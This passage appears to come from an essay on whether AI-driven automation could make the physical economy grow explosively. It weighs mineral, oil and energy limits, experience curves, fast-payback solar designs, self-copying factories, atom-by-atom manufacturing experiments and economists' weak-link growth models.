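|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Lithium | 1.0 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Copper | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
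| Dysprosium | 1.7 times | 4.0 times | 7.0 times |

He groups zinc with copper, nickel and lead, for which he expects a two- to threefold increase over the first several doublings. For iron and other ores, he uses about a 1.5-fold increase. Together, these reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02, which lengthens a doubling by about a week. Even if mines for the first four metals needed 20 times as much equipment, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Mining of all kinds is about 1% of output, and an automated economy uses far more iron than any of the scarcer metals.

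Dysprosium would be harder to obtain. This rare earth keeps the magnets in powerful electric motors working at high temperatures. Deposits contain it mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths, so miners have to extract and process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so robots that used them would need bulkier motors.

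### Reserves and resources

Estimates of how long a metal will last often divide reserves by yearly production, which gives 43 years for copper. But USGS (2026), the American government's geological survey, defines reserves as the part of known deposits that companies could profitably extract at the time of the estimate. Reserves are therefore more like a mining company's working inventory than the total amount left in the ground. Resources also include deposits that are too poor to mine today and some that geologists only expect to find. The world had about 280 million tonnes of copper reserves in 1970 and has since mined 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes.

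Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, the survey's latest summary for the metal, again puts reserves at 980 million tonnes, with mines producing 23 million tonnes in 2025. Known deposits contain 1.5 billion tonnes, and geologists expect undiscovered ones to contain another 3.5 billion. (Binder's figure of 2.1 billion tonnes for known deposits includes 600 million that miners had already extracted.)

By these figures, there is roughly enough copper for the economy to double twice if its methods stay the same. Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. The first doubling would therefore take another 800 million tonnes, which present reserves would cover. The second would take 1.6 billion more, mostly from deposits that nobody has found yet. The third would take a further 3.2 billion, bringing the total to 5.6 billion, which exceeds the survey's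 estimate of all remaining copper.

The cost of extracting this copper would rise steeply long before it ran out. Below a grade of about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock rather than concentrated in separate mineral grains, and getting them out takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder expects the poorest ore in use to be close to this threshold, at about 0.15%, once the economy is ten times its present size.

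Aluminium is the main way around the problem. Flanagan lists it as a substitute for copper in power cables and electrical equipment, and it is far more abundant. An aluminium wire is thicker than a copper wire that carries the same current, but weighs half as much. So 400 million tonnes of aluminium could replace all the copper in use, if all that copper carried current. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. The whole amount would take 6,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), about a fifth of the electricity the world uses in a year. Replacing a scarce metal can therefore increase the demand for energy.

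Nickel could come from the seabed. One region of the Pacific, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, contains about 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose nodules, twice the reserves on land. Nobody had mined them commercially by 2025, mainly because the international authority in charge hadn't settled the rules.

In the near term, metals specialists worry more about how fast mines can expand than about geology, since 800 million tonnes of copper is 35 years of production at the present rate. To supply it within four years, mines would have to produce almost nine times as much as they do now. Vespignani and Smyth (2024), in a working paper on the minerals needed for clean energy, argue that AI could shorten mining projects and lower the risk premium that investors demand. Binder already assumes, in calculating growth rates, that mines can expand whenever somebody pays for the equipment. As with chips,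 metal's small share of total costs doesn't help buyers while they wait for new mines to open.

### Oil, gas and coal

Unlike copper, most oil is destroyed when it is used. Binder estimates that people have burned about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover another 1,500 billion. Roughly a third of the oil burned so far, about 500 billion barrels, went into producing today's buildings and equipment.

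Binder says that building an economy four times the size of today's would largely exhaust the oil. Three more sets of today's capital, at 500 billion barrels each, would take all 1,500 billion, but this excludes the oil that trucks, ships and chemical plants would use during construction. With that oil included, Binder's appendix gives 700 to 1,000 billion barrels for each addition the size of today's economy. The oil would then run out when the economy was 2.5 to 3.1 times its present size, after about one and a half doublings.

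Costs would rise sooner. If oil and gas producers needed five times as much equipment per unit of fuel, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 per year. If they needed 20 times as much, it would fall to 0.23, a doubling every three years. No plausible increase in the cost of metals would have nearly as large an effect.

Readers pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas on a commercial scale, and that producing capital uses less oil than other fuels. Both points make the oil limit less strict. People have used only about 16% of the world's recoverable gas. The rest could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal could last much longer. Climate change would become a serious problem before either ran out.

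### Doubling world energy use again and again

The world now uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW). The table shows how much land solar panels would cover and how much heat human activity would release if that rate kept doubling.

| Doublings | Energy use | Share of land under panels | Heat released per square metre of the Earth's surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 TW | 0.4% | 0.04 watts |
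| 2 | 72 TW | 1.5% | 0.14 watts |
| 4 | 288 TW | 6% | 0.6 watts |
| 6 | 1,152 TW | 24% | 2.3 watts |
| 7 | 2,304 TW | 48% | 4.5 watts |
| 8 | 4,608 TW | 97% | 9 watts |

The land column assumes every site receives 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and that panels turn 20% of it into electricity. Dust, heat and wiring waste a fifth of that electricity, which leaves 32 watts. Many places are less sunny, and solar farms need gaps between their panels, so land would run out sooner than the table shows. But electric motors waste much less energy than engines. Binder assumes one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel, so an electrified economy could do more with the same number of terawatts.

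Climate change would become severe after about four doublings if the mix of fuels stayed the same. Carbon dioxide emissions from energy would rise from about 38 billion tonnes a year to about 600 billion. At the usual estimate of 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, the world would warm by about a quarter of a degree every year. There would be enough coal to reach that level of emissions, so whether climate change limited growth would depend on governments. If they required clean power, growth would continue at the slower rate that solar or nuclear power allows.

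Almost all the energy people use ends up as waste heat, whatever the fuel. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre. Waste heat would reach that level between the sixth and seventh doublings of energy use, even with no emissions. Solar panels would add less heat than the table shows, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. Nuclear plants would add more heat per unit of electricity, because they release about two units of heat for each unit of electricity they generate.

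Particular elements could run short earlier. Binder designed a thin-film solar power system for fast growth, and its demand for iodine and caesium would exceed today's reserves after about two doublings. But iodine is also available from seawater, and other designs might not need caesium.

Most of these limits would take effect too late to prevent a material singularity. After four doublings, the world would be using 16 times as much energy as today. If the first doubling took 4.3 years and the second 2.3, as in the transition model, and each later one took 18 months, the fourth would end about ten years after full automation and the sixth after about 13. The choice between fossil fuels and solar power matters much earlier, because it can more than double the time each doubling takes. An economy that started with fossil fuels and switched later could grow quickly at first, but it would have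 to replace a much larger energy system.

### Can today's costs describe a much larger economy?

Binder's results for metals depend heavily on mining being a small part of the economy. His American data come from mines that work today's deposits at today's scale, so they can't show what happens when every country opens poor deposits at once. The United States is also an odd country to base mining estimates on, since it imported 57% of the copper it used in 2025, according to Flanagan, and Binder's model counts imports as domestic products. The model assumes that mines need more equipment for poorer ores but no more energy or materials per tonne, although poorer ores do require more energy. Because mining is so small, correcting this might change little for the first few doublings, but the error would grow as ores got worse.

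Binder's list of cost multipliers omits gold and silver, which may be a gap because gold is important in electronics. A reader estimated that extracting as much of both metals from common rock as miners now produce from ore would cost more than the entire world economy. That estimate applies only once the ores have run out, so it doesn't show when a shortage would begin. Manufacturers would also use less as prices rose, and could recover gold from jewellery and bank vaults. But if electronics makers couldn't find a substitute, a shortage could matter even though little is spent on gold today.

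Production tables also leave out most damage to water and land. At an average grade of 0.4%, the copper for one doubling of the economy would require 200 billion tonnes of ore, more than 40 times as much as mines processed in 2025. Mills grind the ore to powder and separate the minerals in water, so water use and waste grow with the amount of rock, even if the amount of metal stays the same. Desalination could supply dry regions but would need more energy and pipelines, and storing the waste safely takes land. If companies used cleaner methods, Binder's model would count them as extra equipment, but it leaves out the need for neighbours' consent, as it does with factories.

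The best historical reason to expect substitutes comes from the Industrial Revolution. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses research on why land didn't hold back growth after 1750. Population, wages and capital all rose quickly, which should have made land scarce and rents soar. Rents stayed almost flat, probably because coal and steam power replaced energy that had come from farms and forests. That change took generations, but an economy that doubled every 18 months would have only a few years to replace oil in its trucks and copper in its cables, and to build the mines, smelters and power stations for the substitutes.

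## How much could new technology speed up physical growth?

The growth rates given so far assume methods that manufacturers use now or have used before. With those methods, an automated economy would at best double every four to eight months, and its first doubling would take about four years. A superhuman AI would look for better methods. If it could invent, test and install them within a year or two, the material singularity would closely follow the intelligence explosion.

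### Experience curves

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. An *experience curve* describes how much the cost falls each time total production doubles. For example, if each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, three doublings roughly halve it.

When robots build robots, halving their cost doubles the growth rate of the robot population. Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought found only one experience curve for robots, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which didn't provide its raw data. So they also collected estimates for other industries.

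| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 |

They conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose this takes three doublings, and the first takes a year.

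| Doublings | Time each one takes | Robots at the end, compared with the start | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 3rd | 12 months | 8 times | 3 years |
| 4th to 6th | 6 months | 64 times | 4.5 years |
| 7th to 9th | 3 months | 512 times | 5.25 years |
| 10th to 12th | 6 weeks | 4,096 times | 5.6 years |

Without any improvement, 12 doublings would take 12 years. If nothing stopped the acceleration, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Every experience curve has this effect, because in the growth model dA/dt = cA^φ it makes φ equal to 1 + 1/d, where d is the number of doublings that halve the cost. In the stepwise version shown here, the number becomes infinite after two years if d is 1 and after ten years if d is 5. Real growth would fall behind this path well before then, because nobody can build a factory in a few hours. But none of the first nine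 doublings would have to take less than three months.

The evidence for d is weaker than the list of industries suggests. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' study of how much research it takes to keep improving a technology, so they don't directly measure what manufacturers learn from production. Production in the other industries took decades to grow, which gave engineers time to run tests and suppliers time to develop better tools. Three doublings in three years would allow much less of this work unless AI did the engineering faster. One reader of Forethought's note thought the curve should differ for a superintelligence, which might learn more from each doubling than people do.

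Davidson and Hadshar also extend the curve to the point where they expect energy to limit the number of robots. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered humanoid robots, and each used 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be about 100 trillion of them. Forethought puts the number made so far at under 100,000, which leaves room for about 30 doublings. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, it would fall from a year to about nine hours. If it halved after every five, it would fall to about six days. If it halved after every one, it would fall to less than a second, so the method can't be taken literally.

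Much of this acceleration comes from starting the count with humanoid robots, which are new and rare. Robots also need steel, motors and power stations, which manufacturers have been making for more than a century. The same 5% of sunlight is about 10,000 terawatts (TW), only nine doublings above the 18 TW the world uses now. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, nine doublings would reduce it from one year to about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if some other kind of equipment improved more slowly than robots, it could hold back everything else.

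### A power supply that doubles in two weeks

Binder works out the lightest equipment that could do a job for a year and how much energy it would take to make that equipment, rather than extrapolating from past costs. He applies this method to solar power, which has a longer payback time with present equipment than any other industry he compared.

Better chemistry could speed up growth only a little, because the best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Using less material could help much more. For example, most of an ordinary solar panel's weight helps it survive outdoors for decades. When the power supply doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year is good enough, as with the short-lived machinery described earlier, so it could be much lighter.

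Binder's panel is a plastic film that unrolls across the ground and is held down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Instead of silicon, it uses two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it supplies 40 watts on average, or about 3.5 megajoules a day, so the film alone generates as much energy as it took to make in just over a day.

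Delivering power day and night to a factory 1,000 km away takes much more equipment. The system needs cables, converters, an aluminium transmission line on steel towers, and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. The payback time rises to 10.4 days, and the electrical equipment accounts for nearly two thirds of it. Without batteries, the payback time would be even longer, at 12.3 days, because a line that carries most of its power around noon needs thicker conductors than one with a steady load.

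If factories cost nothing, this system could double every week. But smelters and film plants take energy to build too, and in a fast-growing system most of them are so new that they have made little so far. Binder's estimates for 36 manufacturing processes give

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since g can be at most 1 divided by the payback time, the fastest possible growth is 0.054 a day. The payback time is then 18.7 days and the doubling time 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Even if every shipment along the supply chain took 12 days, it would be about a month at most.

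The AI model Claude estimated the factories' sizes and construction times, which are two to three weeks in most cases. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took 168 days. But the conclusion doesn't depend on building that fast. If every factory took 168 days, the same equations would give a doubling time of about a month, although nearly 40 factories would then be under construction for each one in operation. Binder gets a similar figure, 32 days, assuming that the industries behind the system need as much equipment as they do today.

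Some of the parts are unproven. Perovskite panels of this kind have worked well in laboratories, but nobody makes them on a large scale. The batteries' catalyst has lasted for hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. If it failed, simpler catalysts would work, and the batteries would return 50% of the energy stored in them instead of 55%.

### What faster energy would leave unsolved

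Even with free energy, an economy that used today's methods in all other industries would take five and a half months to double, compared with two weeks for the power supply. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but that vehicles, robots and chips might, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced factories. In his solar design, an aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days to make metal with as much embodied energy as the cell itself, while the factory that makes the converters' silicon switches takes 151 days to make switches with as much embodied energy as the factory. This hardly slows the growth of solar power, which needs few switches, but it would matter more in an economy that needed large quantities of chips.

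Still, the design would speed up power supply, the slowest part of Binder's transition model. A system that matched today's energy use would need 16 million tonnes of copper, or about eight months of mine production. Iodine for the perovskite would be much harder to get, because the system would need 1.6 million tonnes and producers now extract only about 30,000 tonnes a year. Even if an AI finished the design on its first day, it would still have to wait for a huge expansion of iodine production or find a panel that didn't need iodine.

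### Self-copying factories and living things

Engineers worked on self-copying industry long before AI could have run it. In 1980 a NASA summer study designed a factory of about 100 tonnes that would use sunlight and lunar soil to build a copy of itself on the Moon in a year. The study used the term "closure" for how completely such a system can supply its own needs. The factory would import the parts that were hardest to make, such as electronics, from Earth. Even a small gap in closure would require large imports as the factories multiplied. If 5% of each factory's weight came from Earth, the first doubling would require 5 tonnes of imports and the tenth would require 2,560. Nobody has built the factory, so its one-year copying time remains a design estimate.

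Living things copy themselves much faster. Some bacteria double in hours. According to Forethought, fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Bacteria may be too simple to build an industry, so Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on animals with brains, which can respond to their surroundings in more complex ways. They take days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast robot populations could eventually double. They also expect smaller machines to double faster, partly because a small object has more surface area for its weight and can absorb materials more quickly.

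Critics reply that other organisms do most of the work of building an animal. A fly builds its body from amino acids and other compounds that plants and microbes have already made. One critic estimates that building an organism this way takes about 1 megajoule per kilogram, while building machinery from ore takes about 100. At 10 watts per kilogram, the organism could process enough energy to make its own weight in just over a day, while the machinery would need nearly four months. In NASA's terms, a rat colony has very poor closure, because it can't produce the grain it eats.

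Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better example, since it makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles in about 1.5 to 4.5 days. But it takes its carbon from the air and dissolved minerals from water, so it doesn't have to crush rock. It is also almost all leaf, with hardly any stem or root to maintain.

Biology therefore doesn't set a firm limit in either direction. Fruit flies show that a physical system can double in days, but not that one containing steelworks can. Engineers might also build systems that grow faster than organisms, because they can use electric motors and blast furnaces, which were not available to evolution. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls the fruit fly comparison weak evidence, because people can pick a different organism to get the answer they prefer. Binder's solar design is more informative about industry because it includes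 the energy needed to extract metals from ore.

### Building with single atoms

The most ambitious proposal is *atomically precise manufacturing*, in which machines build objects by putting atoms or small groups of atoms exactly where the design requires. K. Eric Drexler proposed it in 1986. Tiny machines would press reactive fragments of molecules against a workpiece to form chemical bonds at chosen spots. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that promotes the idea, describes a factory that might fit on a desk and would turn gases such as propane or acetylene into diamond-like products. Such machines could be very fast because their parts would travel such short distances. If two arms move at the same speed and one is a millionth as long as the other, the shorter arm makes a million times as many strokes per second.

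The chemist Richard Smalley raised the best-known objections. He argued that a machine would need to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its fingers, being made of atoms themselves, wouldn't fit into the space. An atom that stuck to a finger well enough to be carried might also not come off. Drexler answered that the machine would need to control only the reactive fragment, and that enzymes already make reactions happen by holding molecules in the right position. Other difficulties are that atoms vibrate with heat, stray gas molecules stick to reactive surfaces, and a half-finished structure may rearrange itself.

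The argument remained mostly theoretical until CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported a series of experiments. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) introduced the method. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip across a surface. In the inverted version, molecules standing on the surface act as the tips, and a flat silicon chip above them is the workpiece.

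*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing carbon atoms on a silicon chip two at a time. The researchers moved the chip towards a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms until the carbon bonded to the silicon, then pulled the chip away with the pair attached. A single pair ended up as intended in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). Harder steps, such as adding a second pair to extend the first into a chain, worked 84% to 97% of the time. The largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms.

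Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, had less control on bare silicon. The molecule left its carbon behind in only 54% of attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then designed another molecule to remove silicon atoms, with shorter legs and carbon in place of a germanium atom. It succeeded in all 163 attempts, though that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

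These results answer Smalley's second objection for at least one reaction, since the carbon does come off. In a post quoted by Future Timeline (2026), Damian Allis, one of the company's chemists, suggests that the controversy over feasibility may be over. *Mechanosynthesis*, in the cryonics newsletter Biostasis, points out that Drexler never denied the need for error correction and automation, and that the dispute was about something more fundamental. Industrial growth, however, would require both. At a 97% success rate per step, a structure that took 100 steps would come out perfect about once in 20 attempts. Blue and colleagues have shown a first example of repair by removing a stray silicon atom.

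Production would also have to become enormously faster. The company does most of this work at −269°C in a near-perfect vacuum, and each molecule delivers its carbon only once. At one atom per second, placing a millionth of a gram of carbon would take 1.6 billion years. Useful output would require vast numbers of tools working in parallel, and chemists still have to make the tools by ordinary methods. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) considered the technology to be at an early stage, and it still is as a way of manufacturing things. In an older review, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether anyone could build tiny self-copying machines, which the new experiments don't test.

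Even a working nanofactory would need energy. If it stored power overnight and moved it over long distances, it would face much the same limits as the thin solar film and would double in weeks. If it used all its power where and when it was generated, Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

### How far can thinking replace experiments?

An Epoch AI essay quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that superhuman AI would likely develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The essay argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult each technology would be to develop. It recommends choosing one technology, specifying what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take. Epoch AI can think of only one public example, Binder's solar design.

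This kind of work, called exploratory engineering, has had successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to argue that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space:

starting weight ÷ final weight = e^(speed gained ÷ exhaust speed)

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 4 km/s must start at about 9.5 times its final weight to gain 9 km/s. At 1 km/s, roughly what gunpowder provides, it must start at about 8,100 times. Tsiolkovsky could use this calculation to reject gunpowder without launching anything. Arthur C. Clarke similarly worked out how three satellites could relay radio and television around the world, about 19 years before this was practical.

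Epoch AI admits that it picked successful cases. Even in these, a long time passed between the calculation and a working machine. For example, the first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's argument. AI could presumably have shortened that delay, but it is hard to say by how much, because some of it was spent waiting for money and interest rather than for test results.

The carbon experiments show more directly how well theory predicts reactions. Whether the pair of carbon atoms stays on the chip depends on which of two bonds breaks first. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the strengths of these bonds differ by only about 1%, which gave little reason to expect success rates above 90%. Theory did better with the redesigned molecule. Blue and colleagues expected its stronger bond to favour removing silicon, and it did. A superhuman chemist could probably calculate such reactions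 more accurately and skip many trials, but it would still need measurements of the actual surface, including its defects.

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring atom-by-atom manufacturing forward by years or decades. But they warn that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and somebody has to create supply chains for specialised materials. The iodine in Binder's panels is an example of the supply problem.

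As in AI research, extra workers can't shorten a chain of experiments that depend on one another. If a machine needs 20 rounds of prototypes, and each round takes two months, development takes more than three years. Better theory would reduce the number of rounds. If five were enough, development would take ten months.

Durability tests are slow because finding out whether a solar panel survives a year outdoors takes a year, unless heat and strong lamps can reproduce that aging faster. Designing panels for a short life reduces this problem. If a panel takes only weeks to generate the energy used to make it, it is worth making once engineers know it lasts three months, so they could start production after a three-month test.

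Simple improvements are therefore more likely than radical ones to shorten the gap between the two explosions. Thin solar film and short-lived machinery mostly use existing processes, and today's factories could make the first batches while power supply still limited the rest of the economy. Atomically precise manufacturing has no industry to start from, so it would speed up the first doubling only if AI could design most of a nanofactory correctly before anyone had built one.

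## Could AI become superhuman while the physical economy grows slowly?

New technology could shorten the gap between the two explosions, but the gap could last decades if AI became superhuman at everything people do on computers while people still did most physical work, or while voters, governments and companies kept automated factories from spreading. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth*, a 2023 essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes roughly this view. It predicts an intelligence explosion and faster scientific progress, but doubts that GDP could ever grow by 30% a year for long.

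### How weak links limit output

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and suppose that an AI improves itself until it has unlimited productivity at the cognitive tasks. If production also needs physical tasks, such as laying bricks, those tasks still limit output, which may rise only modestly. Economists call such tasks "weak links". Computing offers a precedent. The fastest computer of 2016 calculated more than 100 billion times as fast as the Colossus of 1943, yet economic growth had not accelerated.

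How tightly weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, so more of one can't make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

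Here, s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks. Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP, or half of all pay. Making cognitive labour unlimited would raise GDP by just under a fifth. Spread over ten years, that gain would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

The gain is much larger if σ is higher. GDP rises by 50% at 0.5 and more than triples at 0.75. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for labour and capital in the United States. Those aren't estimates for individual tasks, but they suggest that 0.3 is at the pessimistic end.

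The formula also leaves out what superhuman AI might do for physical technology. In another of their equations, Aghion and colleagues let intelligence speed up innovation in physical tasks, and physical productivity then explodes too. They give two reasons to doubt this result. Natural laws limit some processes, for example by capping the share of a fuel's heat that a power plant can turn into electricity. Good ideas may also be scarce, and greater intelligence doesn't change which ideas there are to find.

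These doubts matter less for Binder's industrial explosion, which copies existing factories and needs no new ideas. It does need machines that can do physical work, so the economic case for decades of slow growth depends mainly on how long humans keep doing that work.

### Do freed workers remove the bottleneck?

Binder argues that production can grow 20-fold despite weak links if one task in 20 still needs people, because freed workers can take over the remaining tasks. He adds that by then, someone will probably have automated those tasks too.

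Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves this out because it keeps each worker in their current task. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, workers can move between tasks, which changes the exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). The table uses both versions to show how much the economy could produce, as a multiple of today's output. It assumes that all tasks start out equally important and that machines do unlimited amounts of the automated ones.

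| σ | Cognitive work automated, nobody moves | 19 tasks in 20 automated, nobody moves | 19 tasks in 20 automated, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | about 1,100 | about 22,000 |

Binder's 20-fold limit assumes that tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If tasks can substitute for each other at all, the limit is higher, because plentiful machine output partly makes up for scarce human work. The large numbers are upper limits, since manufacturers would still have to build the machines. A 20-fold increase is just over four doublings, which would take between four and five years if output doubled every year, or about ten years starting from today's economy, where the first doublings would be slower.

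But this reply is much weaker when AI has automated only office work, because freed workers help most when hardly any human tasks are left, and superhuman AI without capable robots would leave many. In Jones and Tonetti's example, half of all labour is cognitive, so even if every office worker took up physical work, the remaining tasks would have only twice as many people. With σ at 0.3 and no extra equipment, GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The threefold gain estimated earlier for AI-directed workers was larger because it was based on AI also doubling what each worker could do, and on labour and equipment being better substitutes.

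The reply also fails where extra people can't supply what is missing. They may be in the wrong place or lack the skills, as in Timothy B. Lee's example of the Chilean mine. Averages can hide this kind of shortage. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction's share of output would have to rise from under 5% to almost 20%. If people still had to do one task in five on building sites, construction could grow only fivefold before it had to recruit and train workers from elsewhere.

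Binder's second reply is that physical production can multiply whether or not AI replaces doctors, lawyers and babysitters. Jones and Tonetti list work that people may keep doing for several decades: comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Of these, only rewiring is clearly part of building factories. If most spending shifted to human services, GDP might grow slowly while the number of factories doubled every year.

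Weak links in personal services are therefore a reason to doubt only fast GDP growth, while weak links in construction, mining and repair are also a reason to doubt a material singularity.

### Why economists' forecasts are so far apart

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) expects AI to have very small effects. He estimates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to MIT Sloan, he assumes that companies can profitably use AI for only about 5% of tasks within ten years, which would raise American GDP by about 1%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique, gives his estimate of the productivity gain as about 0.06% a year. That is about 0.6% over ten years, which implies an average saving of about 12% if AI affects 5% of tasks.

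This result follows from limited automation, since 12% of 5% is only 0.6%, however plentiful or cheap AI becomes in the tasks it has taken over. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect freezes AI at its 2023 level for a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who share Acemoglu's framework, questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. None of these estimates is about superhuman AI, so they can't show that it would leave growth slow.

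Jones and Tonetti do let automation continue and speed up. To measure its past rate, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each industry since 1920, a step they call "heroic". They find that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people, but if ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that gap could be close to zero for American business as a whole. They also estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 depended on machines taking over further tasks.

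They then project two futures.

| Machines improve as fast as | Growth in income per person | Income |
|---|---|---|
| In American business as a whole | 2% a year now, 2.5% by 2075 | 13% above trend in 2060 |
| In the computer industry | Over 6% a year by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | Infinite before 2060 if machines can do every task |

Jones and Tonetti call the numbers preliminary. Both scenarios base the speed of automation on history, and neither includes a sudden intelligence explosion. In the model, the economy also invests a fifth of its output every year, even when the returns to investing more would be extremely high. The model is therefore better evidence about AI that spreads like earlier machines than about AI that can do any job.

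Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree mainly because economists regard weak links as a serious constraint. They also disagree about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor discusses a version of the model with growth of up to 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

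Superhuman AI could be dangerous even while the economy grows slowly. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that nearly all the weak links in the economy must be removed before growth accelerates, but that the risks could arrive early. An economy with many essential links is easy to disrupt, and someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

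### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine reasons why AI that can replace human labour might not bring growth of 30% a year. They rate how likely each one is to prevent such growth, using terms such as "unlikely" that each stand for a range of probabilities.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs can't expand fast enough | 10–33% |
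| Automation takes a long time | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than it seems | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical laws limit production | 1–10% |
| Statistics fail to record the growth | Under 1% |

Objections that are each unlikely to be right can together make explosive growth unlikely. If the first four objections each had a 20% chance of being right, the next four each had a 5% chance, and all eight were independent, the chance that none was right would be only about one in three. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent, because AI clever enough to get round one obstacle could probably get round others. They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

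Slow automation is the objection most relevant here. If people must keep a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third, automating the rest raises output eightfold. Growth would average 30% a year if this took eight years, but only about 7% if it took 30. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest automation could plausibly take, because the computing power used to train AI grows so quickly. That reasoning applies better to software than to robots, which also need durable hands, repairs and factories.

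The FAI essay replies to Erdil and Besiroglu, whose models rely on output doubling whenever machines and AI workers double. It points out that growth eventually fades if output rises even slightly less than that. This is correct, but the fading could take a long time. If output rose in proportion to capital to the power 0.9, four doublings of capital would cut the growth rate by only about a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6 a year. The objection is therefore much stronger against endless growth than against the first few doublings.

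FAI's point about institutions is harder to answer. Erdil and Besiroglu are encouraged by China, whose economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its fastest. FAI replies that China started from a low base. A person can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles per hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. Under explosive growth, courts, planning offices and property law would have to handle many times as many decisions, and FAI thinks this would require a different political order.

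### Slow adoption and weak demand

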